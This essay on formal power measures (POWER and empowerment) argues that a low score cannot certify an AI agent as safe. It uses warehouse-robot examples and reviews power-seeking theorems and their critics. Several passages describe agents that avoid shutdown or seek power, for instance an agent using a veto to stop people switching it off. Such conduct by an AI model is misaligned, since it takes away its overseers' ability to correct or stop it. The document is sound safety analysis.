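# Why a low formal power score cannot certify an AI agent as safe

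## What a formal power score measures

A formal power score is a number, computed from a model of an agent and its surroundings, that measures either how many different goals the agent could achieve or how much its actions affect what happens later. The two most common scores in the literature are POWER and empowerment. POWER, which Alexander Turner developed with several co-authors, is an average of how well an agent could do across many possible goals. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures in bits how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes.

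Formal power scores matter to AI safety because an agent that can do very little seems unable to do much damage. Whether a low score supports that inference depends on what the score measures.

### A world small enough to compute

Computing a power score requires a world model, usually a Markov decision process. This model lists the possible states of the world and the actions open to the agent. For each pair of state and action, it gives the next state or the probability of each possible next state. These outcomes depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

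Suppose a warehouse robot starts in an entrance, where it can either switch itself off or roll forward to a junction. Once off, it stays off. At the junction it must enter bay A, B or C, and the door locks behind it permanently. The model has six states: the entrance, the junction, the three bays and "off".

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "roll forward, then enter bay B". A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to every state. If the goal is to end up in bay B, bay B might have a reward of 1 and every other state 0. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward with each step of delay, so a reward of 1 counts as γ after one step and γ² after two. It also determines how many future steps effectively count, roughly 1/(1−γ), so changing γ alone can change a power score.

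### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the POWER of a state s as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average, over goals R, of [ V(s, R) − R(s) ]

V(s, R) is the optimal value, the total discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect from state s onwards if the goal were R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the agent's current state, because the agent did nothing to produce it.

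The weights on all later rewards are γ, γ², γ³ and so on. They add up to γ/(1−γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The fraction in front, (1−γ)/γ, is the inverse of this sum, so multiplying by it makes the weights add up to 1 and turns the total into a weighted average of the rewards ahead. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) likewise explains the subtraction as limiting the credit to the agent's ability to shape future states, and the fraction as keeping the result finite.

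Suppose the robot is at the junction, γ is 0.9, the junction has a reward of 0.5, and the bays have rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The best policy enters bay B and collects 0.9 at every later step. Its optimal value is 8.6, made up of 0.5 for the junction and 8.1 for everything after it. Subtracting the 0.5 and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.9, exactly the reward of the best bay in reach. This figure is the attainable value, which measures how well the agent could do at one given goal on a scale from 0 to 1. POWER is the average of the attainable values over a goal distribution, which is a set of goals with a weight for each.

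The formula scores a state, so any two robots with the same actions at the same junction get the same score, whatever their goals. It also assumes the agent follows the best possible policy, even if the agent could never find it. Turner himself pointed out in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that by this standard anybody has the power to win the lottery, since some policy buys the right ticket.

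### The score of an agent that can do nothing

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. The robot that has switched itself off collects the reward of the "off" state forever, so its attainable value is that reward, which averages 1/2. A completely inert agent therefore scores 1/2. Turner and colleagues report this figure for a state with no way out, 2/3 for a state that offers two lasting outcomes, and 3/4 for one that offers three.

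In general, an agent that can step to any of k permanent end states will pick the one with the highest reward, so its score is the expected maximum of k uniform draws between 0 and 1. The probability that all k draws fall below a value x is x^k. The expected maximum is the area under 1 − x^k from 0 to 1, which is k/(k+1). The score is therefore 1/2 with one end state, 3/4 with three, and 9/10 with nine.

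A low POWER score is therefore one near 0.5, the score of an inert agent. This is the minimum, not half of full power. A score of only 0.67 already means the agent can choose between two permanent futures.

The lowest possible score depends on the goal distribution, because an inert agent scores the average reward, across goals, of the state it is stuck in. If each goal rewards just one state, picked at random from a hundred, the inert agent scores 0.01, so a low score in that setting is close to zero. A score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the goal distribution used to compute it.

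Turner and colleagues prove that the score also has a ceiling, which is the expected reward of the best state in the whole model. A state reaches this ceiling if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there. With uniform rewards and only three states, the ceiling is 3/4. A score of 0.74 would then indicate almost total control of everything in the model, but in a model with a thousand states it would indicate control of only a small part of what is possible.

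The rule k/(k+1) counts only outcomes that the agent can keep. In one example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can stay in its current state or visit a neighbouring state, from which it must return immediately. The first state scores (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which is nearly 2/3 when γ is close to 0 and falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1. Over a long horizon, an outcome that the agent can reach only every other step adds little.

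### Empowerment

Empowerment starts from information theory and leaves rewards out altogether. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of a channel whose input is the agent's actions and whose output is the agent's later sensor readings:

Empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; later observations)

I stands for mutual information: the number of bits by which knowledge of the action reduces uncertainty about the later observation. If every action leads to the same reading, it is zero. The maximum runs over every possible pattern of choice, so the result describes the influence that the agent could have and not what it does. Salge and colleagues are explicit about this. (A variant called effective empowerment uses the agent's recorded choices instead.)

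In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. The robot at the junction can reach three bays, so its score is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Salge and colleagues illustrate the same count with a maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stand still. There are 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, but many end on the same square, and the formula counts each square only once. On an open grid without edges, the agent can reach 61 squares in five steps, which gives 5.9 bits. From the closed end of a corridor it can reach six, which gives 2.6 bits (both figures are calculated here).

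Noise lowers empowerment. If the robot has two buttons, left and right, that always work, its empowerment is 1 bit. If each button does the opposite one time in ten, empowerment drops to about 0.53 bits. If each does the opposite half the time, it drops to zero, although the robot still moves at every press. Empowerment also counts only effects that reach the agent's own sensors, so Salge and colleagues describe a value of zero as no influence *that the agent can perceive*.

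An inert agent has the lowest score on both measures, but the scores rise at very different rates as an agent gains options. The table gives both scores for an agent that can step to any of k permanent end states. The POWER scores assume uniform rewards, and the empowerment scores assume that the agent can tell the end states apart.

| End states in reach (k) | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
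| 1 (inert) | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 1.58 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 3.17 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 6.63 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 9.96 |

In such worlds both scores rank every agent in the same order, but in other worlds they can disagree. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to count, and they give an example in which its value keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a clearer case of disagreement. It studies how much power a person keeps when a robot assists them, and compares empowerment with a measure that, like POWER, depends on how well the person could attain each of a set of goals.

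In their example, the person has four possible goals and three time steps. One version of the robot gives the person seven switches that don't affect any goal. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits, but they can't reach any of their goals. The other version freezes the switches and makes all four goals reachable, which leaves 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. Both counts are of whole histories, not just end states. The person therefore scores lower with the robot that lets them reach any of their possible goals.

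Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed that case to make the measures disagree, so it shows that they can disagree but not whether they usually do. They also simulated 1,000 random environments, with 50 states each, that they had not designed to produce disagreement. In each environment, they ranked the states by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with goal attainment. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The measures are related, but much too loosely for a low score on one to imply a low score on the other.

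### Where the measures came from

POWER was designed to make an older argument precise. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others had argued that intelligent agents with very different aims would adopt some of the same means, a claim known as instrumental convergence. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) states a version in which most objectives are best served by gaining power and resources. Nobody could prove this or find out where it fails while "power" and "most" were undefined.

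The robot at the entrance shows how the proof works. It can end up permanently in one of four states: "off", bay A, bay B or bay C. For any goal under which "off" is the best of the four, swapping the rewards of "off" and bay A gives a new goal under which rolling forward is best. The same swap works for bays B and C, so the goals that favour staying on outnumber the goals that favour switching off by three to one. This count assumes a horizon long enough for the brief stop at the junction not to matter. Turner and colleagues prove general theorems of this type for environments with the right symmetries, and many environments in which an agent can be shut down have these symmetries.

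The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) concern optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent observes completely, and the paper states that they do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds a similar tendency using a different definition of power. It counts an agent as more powerful when it can achieve a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent with random goals is then more than 50% likely, but not certain, to take the path that gives it more power.

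Empowerment has a different origin. Salge and colleagues begin with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. The measure formalises that kind of preparedness. Its inventors intended high empowerment as a goal for agents, such as robots with no assigned task, and saw the measure as a possible stand-in for the evolutionary fitness of organisms.

Neither measure began as a safety test. Turner and colleagues treat power-seeking as relative, with one action seeking more POWER than another, and their theory sets no threshold below which an agent is harmless.

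### Ability, inclination and harm

People may take a low score as evidence about an agent's ability, inclination, or expected harm. Ability is what the agent could bring about if it tried. Inclination is what it tends to do, given its actual goals. Expected harm is the damage each possible outcome would do, weighted by how likely that outcome is.

POWER and empowerment both measure ability. POWER averages over goals that the agent may not have, and empowerment takes a maximum over patterns of action that the agent may never use. In the AXRP interview, Turner gives a clear example of an agent with ability but no matching inclination. Its goal gives a reward of 1 if it dies and 0 otherwise, so its best policy is to die immediately, even though it may have an enormous range of options.

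Even across many goals, an agent may not be inclined to seek the state that gives it the most ability. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The route to greater POWER is optimal for only a third of the goals. It keeps one extra ending available, but it is a detour for every goal that has no use for that ending.

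A power score is even further from measuring harm. Turner told AXRP that seeking power "isn't intrinsically a bad thing", since an agent could seek it responsibly. He also said that if you learn that an AI is not seeking power, you know that it is not ruining things for you, "perhaps". A low score doesn't establish that an AI is not seeking power, because it measures only the power the AI has. The robot behind the locked door of bay B scores 1/2 whatever its goal is, even if that goal rewards every state except bay B.

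Both formulas also leave out how bad an outcome is for people and how likely the agent is to choose it. If bay C contained a valve that floods the town, the junction would still score 3/4 and 1.58 bits, as it did when all three bays held cardboard boxes.

Certifying an agent as safe based on a power score would mean treating the score as sufficient grounds for deploying the agent without relying on any other safeguard, such as monitoring, restricted permissions, or human approval of risky steps. This requires much stronger evidence than using the score as one piece of evidence among several. A measure of ability could justify certification only if it showed that the agent was so limited that its inclinations and the stakes made no difference.

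## What a low score would have to show before it could certify safety

An evaluator can show that an agent has options by pointing to them. The warehouse robot at the junction scores 3/4 because the model contains a route to each of three bays, and anyone who doubts the score can trace them. Showing that an agent is too limited to be dangerous is much harder, because the evaluator has to rule out every dangerous course of action, including those nobody has thought of. The evaluator also has to rule them out in the world, but the score describes only the model.

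Suppose an engineer discovers an unlocked hatch that leads from the junction to a yard, with no way back. The robot can ignore the hatch, so the hatch can't make it worse at any goal, and its score rises from 3/4 to 4/5. If the hatch is in bay B instead, the robot locked in there could have left all along. Its score should have been 2/3, not 1/2, and anyone who judged it safe because it had no options made a mistake. Since an extra option never lowers the score, discovering one can overturn a low score but not a high one.

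High scores have a different weakness. The model may include options that don't exist in reality, such as going through a door that has jammed. An evaluator can check that option by trying the door, but has no comparable test for everything the model leaves out.

### From "low score" to "safe"

Six premises carry an evaluator from "this agent has a low power score" to "this agent is safe to deploy without other safeguards":

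1. The goal distribution includes the goals that would lead the agent to cause serious harm, with enough weight to affect the score.
2. The horizon is long enough to take in the harm and every step that leads up to it.
3. The world model contains every option that the agent really has.
4. An agent with few options can have only small effects.
5. The agent showed the best it could do, if the evaluator estimated the score from its behaviour.
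6. Nothing, including the agent and its training, pushed the score down while leaving the danger in place.

All six premises have to hold. An evaluator who is 95% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 74% sure that all six hold (0.95⁶). Under the same assumption, being 99% sure of all six would require being about 99.8% sure of each. The premises probably aren't independent, since a careless modeller is likely to get several wrong together, and in that case the probability that all six hold is somewhat higher than the product of their separate probabilities. If one of the premises is false, the agent may still be harmless, but the score is no longer a reason to think so.

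### The best case for a low score

The most persuasive argument for trusting a low score is that the score already assumes perfect play. For each goal, exact POWER uses the value of the best policy in the model. If the model is correct and complete, no agent can beat that policy, so no agent's average over all the goals can exceed the score. In a state with an exact score of 0.51, for example, no agent can average more than 0.51.

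Turner and colleagues illustrate the gap between real and perfect play with a model that has five possible end states and an astronomically large number of actions. Two of the end states can each be reached by only one action, so an agent exploring by trial and error will almost certainly never find them. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random averages 1/2. Once it has learned to reach the three easy end states, it averages 3/4. Only an agent that has worked out the entire model reaches the exact score, 5/6. The lottery-ticket problem is another case of this gap, and the error from assuming perfect play always makes the agent look more able than it is.

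An exact power score can overstate what an agent is able to do, which is the safer error for someone worried about missing a danger. Most tests of ability understate it, because they record only what the agent managed to do on the day, and better prompts or more training may later reveal more. An exact score already allows for any improvement in skill that doesn't give the agent new actions. Computing it also doesn't involve watching the agent, so there is no need to assume that the agent showed the best it could do.

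Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks are only partly observable, which limits what their theory can predict about behaviour. The ceiling still holds for these tasks, because an agent that sees less can't outperform a perfect player that sees everything.

If the model is correct and the horizon is long, an exact score will also be high when the agent is only one step from becoming powerful. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their scores differ by at most 1−γ. With γ at 0.99, that is at most 0.01. A similar limit applies when the agent can't reverse the step. If it can move with certainty to a state that scores 0.9, its present state must score at least 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89 (calculated here).

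The ceiling applies only to the average across goals, though. The robot locked in bay B scores 1/2, but if its goal is to be there, it has achieved that goal completely.

Some designers of power measures deliberately make the score independent of which goals an agent can achieve. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which proposes a measure of people's power, includes this as an axiom called "neutrality". The score can still depend on how attainable the goals are. Under the resulting formula, a person who can choose between k goals and be certain of attaining the chosen one has log₂ k bits of power. Someone who is certain of attaining one goal and has no chance at any other therefore has 0 bits, whether that goal is making a cup of tea or burning down a city. Neutrality makes sense in a measure of how free people are to pursue their own ends. In a safety test for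 an AI agent, it would mean that the ability to do something terrible counted for no more than the ability to do something trivial.

### Why a high score doesn't establish danger

High scores are also imperfect evidence. An estimate based on behaviour can be too high, and an agent may have no reason to seek the power available to it. At the fork between states with POWER 3/4 and 2/3, for example, only a third of the goals favour the stronger state, because its extra outcome is useful only for those goals.

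Those goals gain 1/4 on average from having the extra outcome (calculated here), which raises the average over all goals by 1/12. Turner and colleagues say the mismatch arises because POWER depends on the mean of what an agent could attain, whereas the share of goals that favour an action behaves more like a median. A large benefit to a minority of goals raises the mean without changing what most goals favour.

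Christian Tarsney proves a more general limit in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. His proof compares two positions, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. In one, the agent can veto any one outcome, and chance then picks evenly among the other nine. In the other, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4, which leaves 1/12 for each of the rest. The table shows how well an agent could expect to do in each position, depending on its goals. The bottom row and the "no choice" column, in which chance picks evenly among all ten outcomes, are this report's own calculations.

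| Goals | No choice | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome but one is worth 1, the other 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1, every other 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Each outcome has an independent uniform value | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

In Tarsney's terms, an agent that is "easy to please" should choose the veto, and one that is "hard to please" should choose the boost. No single ranking of the two positions can predict both choices, so an observer must know something about an agent's goals to tell which position it would prefer. POWER can rank them only after someone has chosen a goal distribution, and a different distribution can reverse the order.

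The veto also shows that a score near the minimum can rule out very little. Under uniform values, the veto scores 0.55, barely more than having no choice. But if one of the ten outcomes is that people switch the agent off, and the agent wants only to avoid that, the veto guarantees that it succeeds.

An agent's goals make much less difference to how attractive power is at the very top of the scale. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty is in the best possible position whatever its goals, and Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. He adds that this may not tell us much about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking more power has downsides. No similar result holds at the bottom of the scale, because an agent with no options may already have everything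 it wants, or nothing.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five objections to theorems such as those of Turner and colleagues. One is that they show only that many goals favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas an argument for catastrophe needs agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad compares power to money, which is useful for most people's goals but doesn't lead most people to rob banks.

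Another objection is that the threat may be easy to fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. If real agents would do so, designers could simply tell them about Dreamland. If real agents would notice that its states are all much alike, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The example also shows that an agent with a high score can be harmless. In a Dreamland with 99 states, any of which the agent can stay in, the agent has a POWER of 0.99 under uniform rewards (calculated here), even though it can only do harmless things.

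In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2024), Thorstad adds that the theorems count rearrangements of an agent's goal, while the agent acts only on the goal it has. A person deciding whether to help an old lady cross the street doesn't become more likely to harm her because there are many ways to harm her. The paper's other objections are that the theorems use simple reinforcement learning to model a supposedly superintelligent agent, assume almost nothing about its designers, and leave out any understanding of morality.

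Some of these objections have answers. Tarsney obtains similar results for agents that care only about final outcomes, without the discounting and step-by-step rewards of reinforcement learning, though he still assumes that agents maximise expected utility. He also argues that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good goals, but say it may be hard to find goals that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to a related critique by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. It derives the direction of the incentive from premises about an agent's persistence, without using a distribution over goals, but concedes that this gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

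None of these replies shows that the goals of real AI systems resemble random draws, and Tarsney says he hasn't argued that they do. Thorstad is therefore right that the theorems alone don't predict catastrophe. But his objections don't make a low score more reassuring. If the danger depends mainly on what an agent values and not on how many options it has, having few options is weak evidence of safety.

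### How far the asymmetry goes

Neither a high score nor a low one shows what an agent will try to do. A low score is more informative about average ability. If the model is correct and complete, an exact low score limits the average ability of any agent in the same position, whereas an exact high score may depend on plans that the actual agent will never find.

Low scores become weaker evidence than high ones when someone uses them to rule out a particular harm. One overlooked option, or one dangerous goal with little weight in the average, can invalidate that inference even if the evaluator modelled everything else correctly.

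The consequences of a mistake also differ. Reading too much into a high score may lead someone to add unnecessary monitoring or restrictions. But someone who certifies an agent because of a low score goes without those protections, so if the score is misleading, there may be nothing left to catch the error.

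## Choosing the goals: general ability or one catastrophic outcome

A low score can support a claim of safety only if the goal distribution gives enough weight to goals that would lead to serious harm. Many of the random goals used to compute the warehouse robot's POWER scores favour a catastrophe, but the distribution doesn't distinguish the catastrophe from any other state, so harm has no effect on the score.

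### Swapping a harmless outcome for a catastrophic one

Putting the valve that floods the town in bay C doesn't change the junction's POWER, because the random rewards don't depend on what each bay holds. If a goal gives bay A a reward of 0.3 and bay C a reward of 0.8, the goal with those rewards swapped is equally likely, so the average over all goals is the same whichever bay holds the valve. Empowerment doesn't change either, because it counts a flood as one outcome, just like a stack of boxes.

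The table compares agents that can step to any of several permanent end states (calculated here).

| End states in reach | POWER | Empowerment (bits) | Can cause the catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 harmless | 0.6667 | 1.00 | No |
| 1 harmless, 1 catastrophic | 0.6667 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 99 harmless | 0.9900 | 6.63 | No |
| 100 harmless | 0.9901 | 6.64 | No |
| 99 harmless, 1 catastrophic | 0.9901 | 6.64 | Yes |

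An evaluator who approved every agent with a POWER below 0.7 would approve the agent with one harmless and one catastrophic outcome, and reject the agent with ninety-nine harmless outcomes. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because each dangerous agent in the table has the same score as a harmless one.

The more options an agent already has, the less the option of causing a catastrophe adds to its power score. Going from k end states to k+1 raises POWER by 1/((k+1)(k+2)), which is 1/6 when k is 1 but only about 0.0001 when k is 99. Going from 99 end states to 100 raises empowerment by 0.0145 bits. An evaluator who estimated POWER by sampling random goals would need about 10,000 of them just to reduce the typical sampling error to the size of that change in POWER.

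Other general measures also fail to distinguish catastrophic outcomes from harmless ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* considers one that averages, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability with which the agent could land in that set. For an agent that can choose freely among k end states, the average is 1 − 1/2^k, because the agent can reach every set except those that contain none of its k end states. An agent with two end states scores 3/4, whether the second is a flood or a stack of boxes.

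Measures are built this way because someone trying to predict an agent's behaviour may not know its goals. In everyday use, as the same paper points out, "power" can mean the ability to get what you want, which can't be judged without knowing what you want. The paper therefore looks for a kind of power that stays the same when outcomes are swapped, and draws its random goals from a distribution that favours no outcome over another.

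That is a reasonable way to represent ignorance about what an agent wants, but it leaves out what the evaluator knows about which outcomes are bad for people.

### How tightly a score limits one goal

A score can say something about a particular goal if the evaluator knows how much weight that goal has. The score is a weighted sum of attainable values:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Here w is the weight of a goal and a is its attainable value. Since neither can be negative, no single term can be larger than the total. For a catastrophe with weight w, it follows that

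attainable value ≤ score / w

If the goal gives a reward of 1 for the catastrophe and 0 for everything else, its attainable value is the highest probability of catastrophe that any policy could achieve, apart from a reduction for delay.

Suppose a model has a million possible outcomes, each treated as a goal with weight one millionth, and an agent scores only 0.00001. Dividing the score by the weight gives an upper bound of 10 on the agent's attainable value for any one goal. Attainable values can't exceed 1, so this bound excludes nothing. An agent that could bring about any of ten outcomes with certainty, and none of the others, would have exactly this score, and the ten could be any of the million.

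A lower score wouldn't help. One of the million outcomes will happen whatever the agent does, so even an inert agent scores one millionth. The score divided by the weight is therefore always at least 1, and the bound alone can't rule anything out when the goals cover every outcome with equal weight.

Unequal weights can make the bound useful. If the catastrophe has a weight of 0.2 and the agent scores 0.01, the attainable value for the catastrophe is at most 0.05, so no policy has more than about a 5% chance of causing it. But few people would accept a 5% chance of flooding a town. To lower the limit to one in a million, the score would have to be 0.0000002 or less.

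The harmless goals in the average can make such a score impossible. Suppose the remaining weight of 0.8 is spread evenly over ninety-nine harmless outcomes, and the agent is stuck in one of them. It fully attains that outcome, so it scores about 0.0081 even though it can't do anything. Under the bound, its chance of causing the catastrophe could be as high as 4%, when the real chance is zero.

An evaluator who knows about that harmless outcome can subtract its share from the score. If the agent scores 0.01, this leaves about 0.0019 for all the other goals, and the limit on the catastrophe falls from 5% to just under 1%. Subtracting the shares of other known outcomes lowers the limit further. But an evaluator who examines attainable values one by one might as well examine the catastrophe's directly.

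With equal weights, the score also depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. Suppose a model of a warehouse has ten outcomes, and the agent can reach only two of them, one harmless and one catastrophic. It scores 0.2. If a second modeller splits the eight outcomes that the agent can't reach into 998, the score drops to 0.002, although the agent can still cause the catastrophe as easily as before.

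### Getting any score by choosing the distribution

Turner and colleagues point out that a suitable goal distribution gives maximal POWER even to the inert state. In the warehouse, that distribution puts all its weight on the goal of being switched off. A robot that is already off attains this goal and scores the maximum of 1. A robot at the junction can no longer switch itself off, so its correctly calculated score is 0, even if one of the bays in front of it holds the valve.

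They respond by taking one distribution and producing every version of it that reshuffles which state gets which reward. They then count how many versions give one state more POWER than another, and liken this to a vote.

If the goal rewards just one of the warehouse's six states, the junction is better than "off" under three of the six possible goals, worse under one, and tied under two. Staying on came out ahead by the same margin across the robot's possible goals. Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options, in a precise sense, never loses such a comparison.

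The vote shows which of two states has more power under most distributions, but not whether the distribution behind a reported score is in that majority. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that some distributions may be more likely in practice than others, though the vote counts them equally.

A distribution that treats all states alike avoids this problem, since reshuffling leaves it unchanged. But it also gives a flood the same weight as a stack of boxes. To learn anything about a catastrophe from the score, the evaluator has to give up this neutrality and decide which outcomes matter.

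### The older debate about counting options

Economists ran into a similar problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus of options by the freedom they give the person choosing. They proposed three axioms:

1. All menus with just one option offer the same freedom.
2. A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
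3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change which menu offers more freedom.

Each axiom sounds plausible, but together they allow only one ranking, which just counts the options. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this a "naive principle".

This result follows from the axioms. By the first axiom, a menu whose only option is stacking boxes offers the same freedom as one whose only option is flooding the town. By the third axiom, the two menus remain equal if sweeping the floor is added to both, so "stack boxes or sweep the floor" offers exactly as much freedom as "flood the town or sweep the floor". Repeating this kind of swap shows that all menus of the same size offer equal freedom, and the second and third axioms imply that larger menus offer more freedom than smaller ones.

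Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakens the axioms to find which one is responsible. If a second option may leave freedom unchanged instead of always increasing it, the axioms allow only one more ranking, which treats all menus as equal. If the third axiom also covers only adding options and not removing them, the axioms allow only counts that stop rising at some number of options. None of these rankings can distinguish the boxes from the flood. Foster concludes that the key axiom is the first, which ignores what the options are.

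The POWER and empowerment scores in the table of end states rank agents in this way, by counting. POWER also resembles a measure of freedom that the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995. Arrow's measure takes the value of the best option on a menu under each set of preferences the chooser might have, and averages these values, weighted by how likely each set is. Foster shows that this average also reduces to a count if all possible preference orderings are equally likely and an option's value is the number of options it beats or ties with.

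The economist Amartya Sen objected to ignoring the quality of options when measuring freedom. In an example that Foster bases on Sen's work, one menu has a "great", a "terrific" and a "wonderful" option, and another has a "bad", an "awful" and a "dismal" one. Under a pure count, the two menus offer equal freedom. Foster defends counting only for cases where nobody has any information about the options' quality, which he considers unrealistic. He also mentions Klemisch-Ahlert's proposal to count the characteristics of options instead of the options themselves, which might make a score less sensitive to how finely a modeller divides outcomes.

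Sen's objection also applies to power scores, but the natural way to fix a measure of freedom is wrong for a safety test. In Foster's version of the example, adding the bad, awful and dismal options to a menu that already has a good one makes no difference, because the chooser would never pick them. This works because the chooser also lives with the result. When an AI agent chooses, other people may have to live with the result, and the agent may prefer the option they consider dismal.

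Another case in Foster's paper is closer to the evaluator's problem. If your mortal enemy will choose for you from a menu, you should judge the menu by its worst option, and adding options can make it worse but never better. An evaluator can apply this rule without believing the agent is hostile. If nobody knows what the agent wants and there will be no other safeguards, the evaluator should check the worst thing the agent could do.

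### Weighting the harms or taking the worst one

The two main ways to make a score reflect harm both begin with a list of catastrophic outcomes. A harm-weighted score gives these outcomes most or all of the weight in the average. A worst-case score replaces the average with the highest value the agent can attain for any outcome on the list.

Suppose a model has a hundred outcomes, five of them catastrophic. The table compares three agents, using figures calculated for this report. The harm-weighted score here is an equally weighted average over the five catastrophes. The last column gives each agent's highest achievable probability of causing at least one of them.

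| What the agent can do | Average over all 100 outcomes | Harm-weighted | Worst-case | Any catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose any of 60 harmless outcomes | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose a harmless outcome or one particular catastrophe | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choose a harmless outcome or a gamble that leads to one of the five catastrophes, each with probability 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

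Under the general average, the harmless agent scores thirty times as high as the two dangerous ones. Harm-weighting ranks the agents correctly, but it is still an average, so adding unlikely outcomes can lower the score. The agent that could cause one catastrophe with certainty has a harm-weighted score of 0.20, which falls to 0.01 if a committee adds ninety-five far-fetched disasters that the agent could not cause.

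A worst-case score never falls when the list gets longer. It also avoids arguments about weights, because it equals the highest harm-weighted score that any weights could give, which comes from putting all the weight on the most attainable catastrophe. Foster suggests a related check for Arrow's measure, testing whether a comparison between two menus holds under every possible assignment of probabilities.

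The gamble shows a weakness of scoring each outcome separately and taking the worst case. The agent has only a 20% chance of causing any particular catastrophe, so its worst-case score is 0.20, even though it can guarantee that one of them happens. Evaluators can fix this by adding a goal that rewards any outcome on the list.

The worst-case score also does not measure how bad each outcome is. If the list includes both a broken window and a flooded town, an agent that can easily break a window scores 1, and the evaluator cannot tell from the score whether it could also flood the town. The evaluator can restrict the list to outcomes of similar severity or set a separate limit for each outcome.

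Another option is to assign a number to the damage from each outcome and calculate the highest expected damage an agent could cause if damage were its only goal. Suppose a broken window counts as 1 and a flood as 1,000. If an agent can either break a window for certain or attempt a flood with a 1% chance of success, the result is 10, from attempting the flood. No agent in that position can cause more expected damage, whatever its real goal. But the result depends on the numbers chosen, and people may disagree about whether a flood is a thousand or a million times as bad as a broken window.

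### Whether listing the catastrophes makes a power measure unnecessary

Someone might object that an evaluator who can list the catastrophes doesn't need a power measure, because the evaluator can ask whether the agent could cause each one. Safety engineers routinely ask such questions without averaging over goals.

The objection is right about averaging. A worst-case score doesn't measure general ability, and the evaluator gains nothing by averaging the attainable value for causing a flood with those for stacking boxes.

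Calculating the attainable value is still useful because naming a catastrophe is much easier than listing all the ways to cause it. The evaluator only has to write "the town floods", and an exact calculation finds the best policy for causing the flood, even if it involves a sequence of steps nobody had considered. People who look for dangerous routes one at a time can't be sure they have found the best one. However, the calculation covers only routes that exist in the model.

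A general score might also help with catastrophes that nobody put on the list. Suppose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent can change the probability of some permanent outcome by an amount δ by choosing one policy over another. If the outcome's reward is r, being able to choose the policy that makes the outcome more likely is worth at least δ × (r − 1/2) on average. When r is below 1/2, the agent can stick with the other policy and lose nothing. Averaged over all values of r, the choice is worth at least δ/8, so the agent's POWER must be at least 1/2 + δ/8. Turning this around (the derivation is original here) gives

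largest change in any outcome's probability ≤ 8 × (POWER − 1/2)

With an exact score of 0.501, the agent can't change the probability of any outcome in the model by more than 0.008, including outcomes nobody has listed. At 0.51 the limit is 0.08. At 0.55, the score of the agent that could veto one of ten outcomes, the limit is 0.4. From 0.625 upwards the limit is 1 or more, so it rules nothing out. An agent that can either guarantee a flood or leave the result to chance among a very large number of other outcomes scores only just above 0.625.

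A general score can therefore make up for an incomplete list only if the agent is almost inert. An agent that can freely choose which of two bays to occupy permanently already scores 0.667, and most useful agents have more choice than that.

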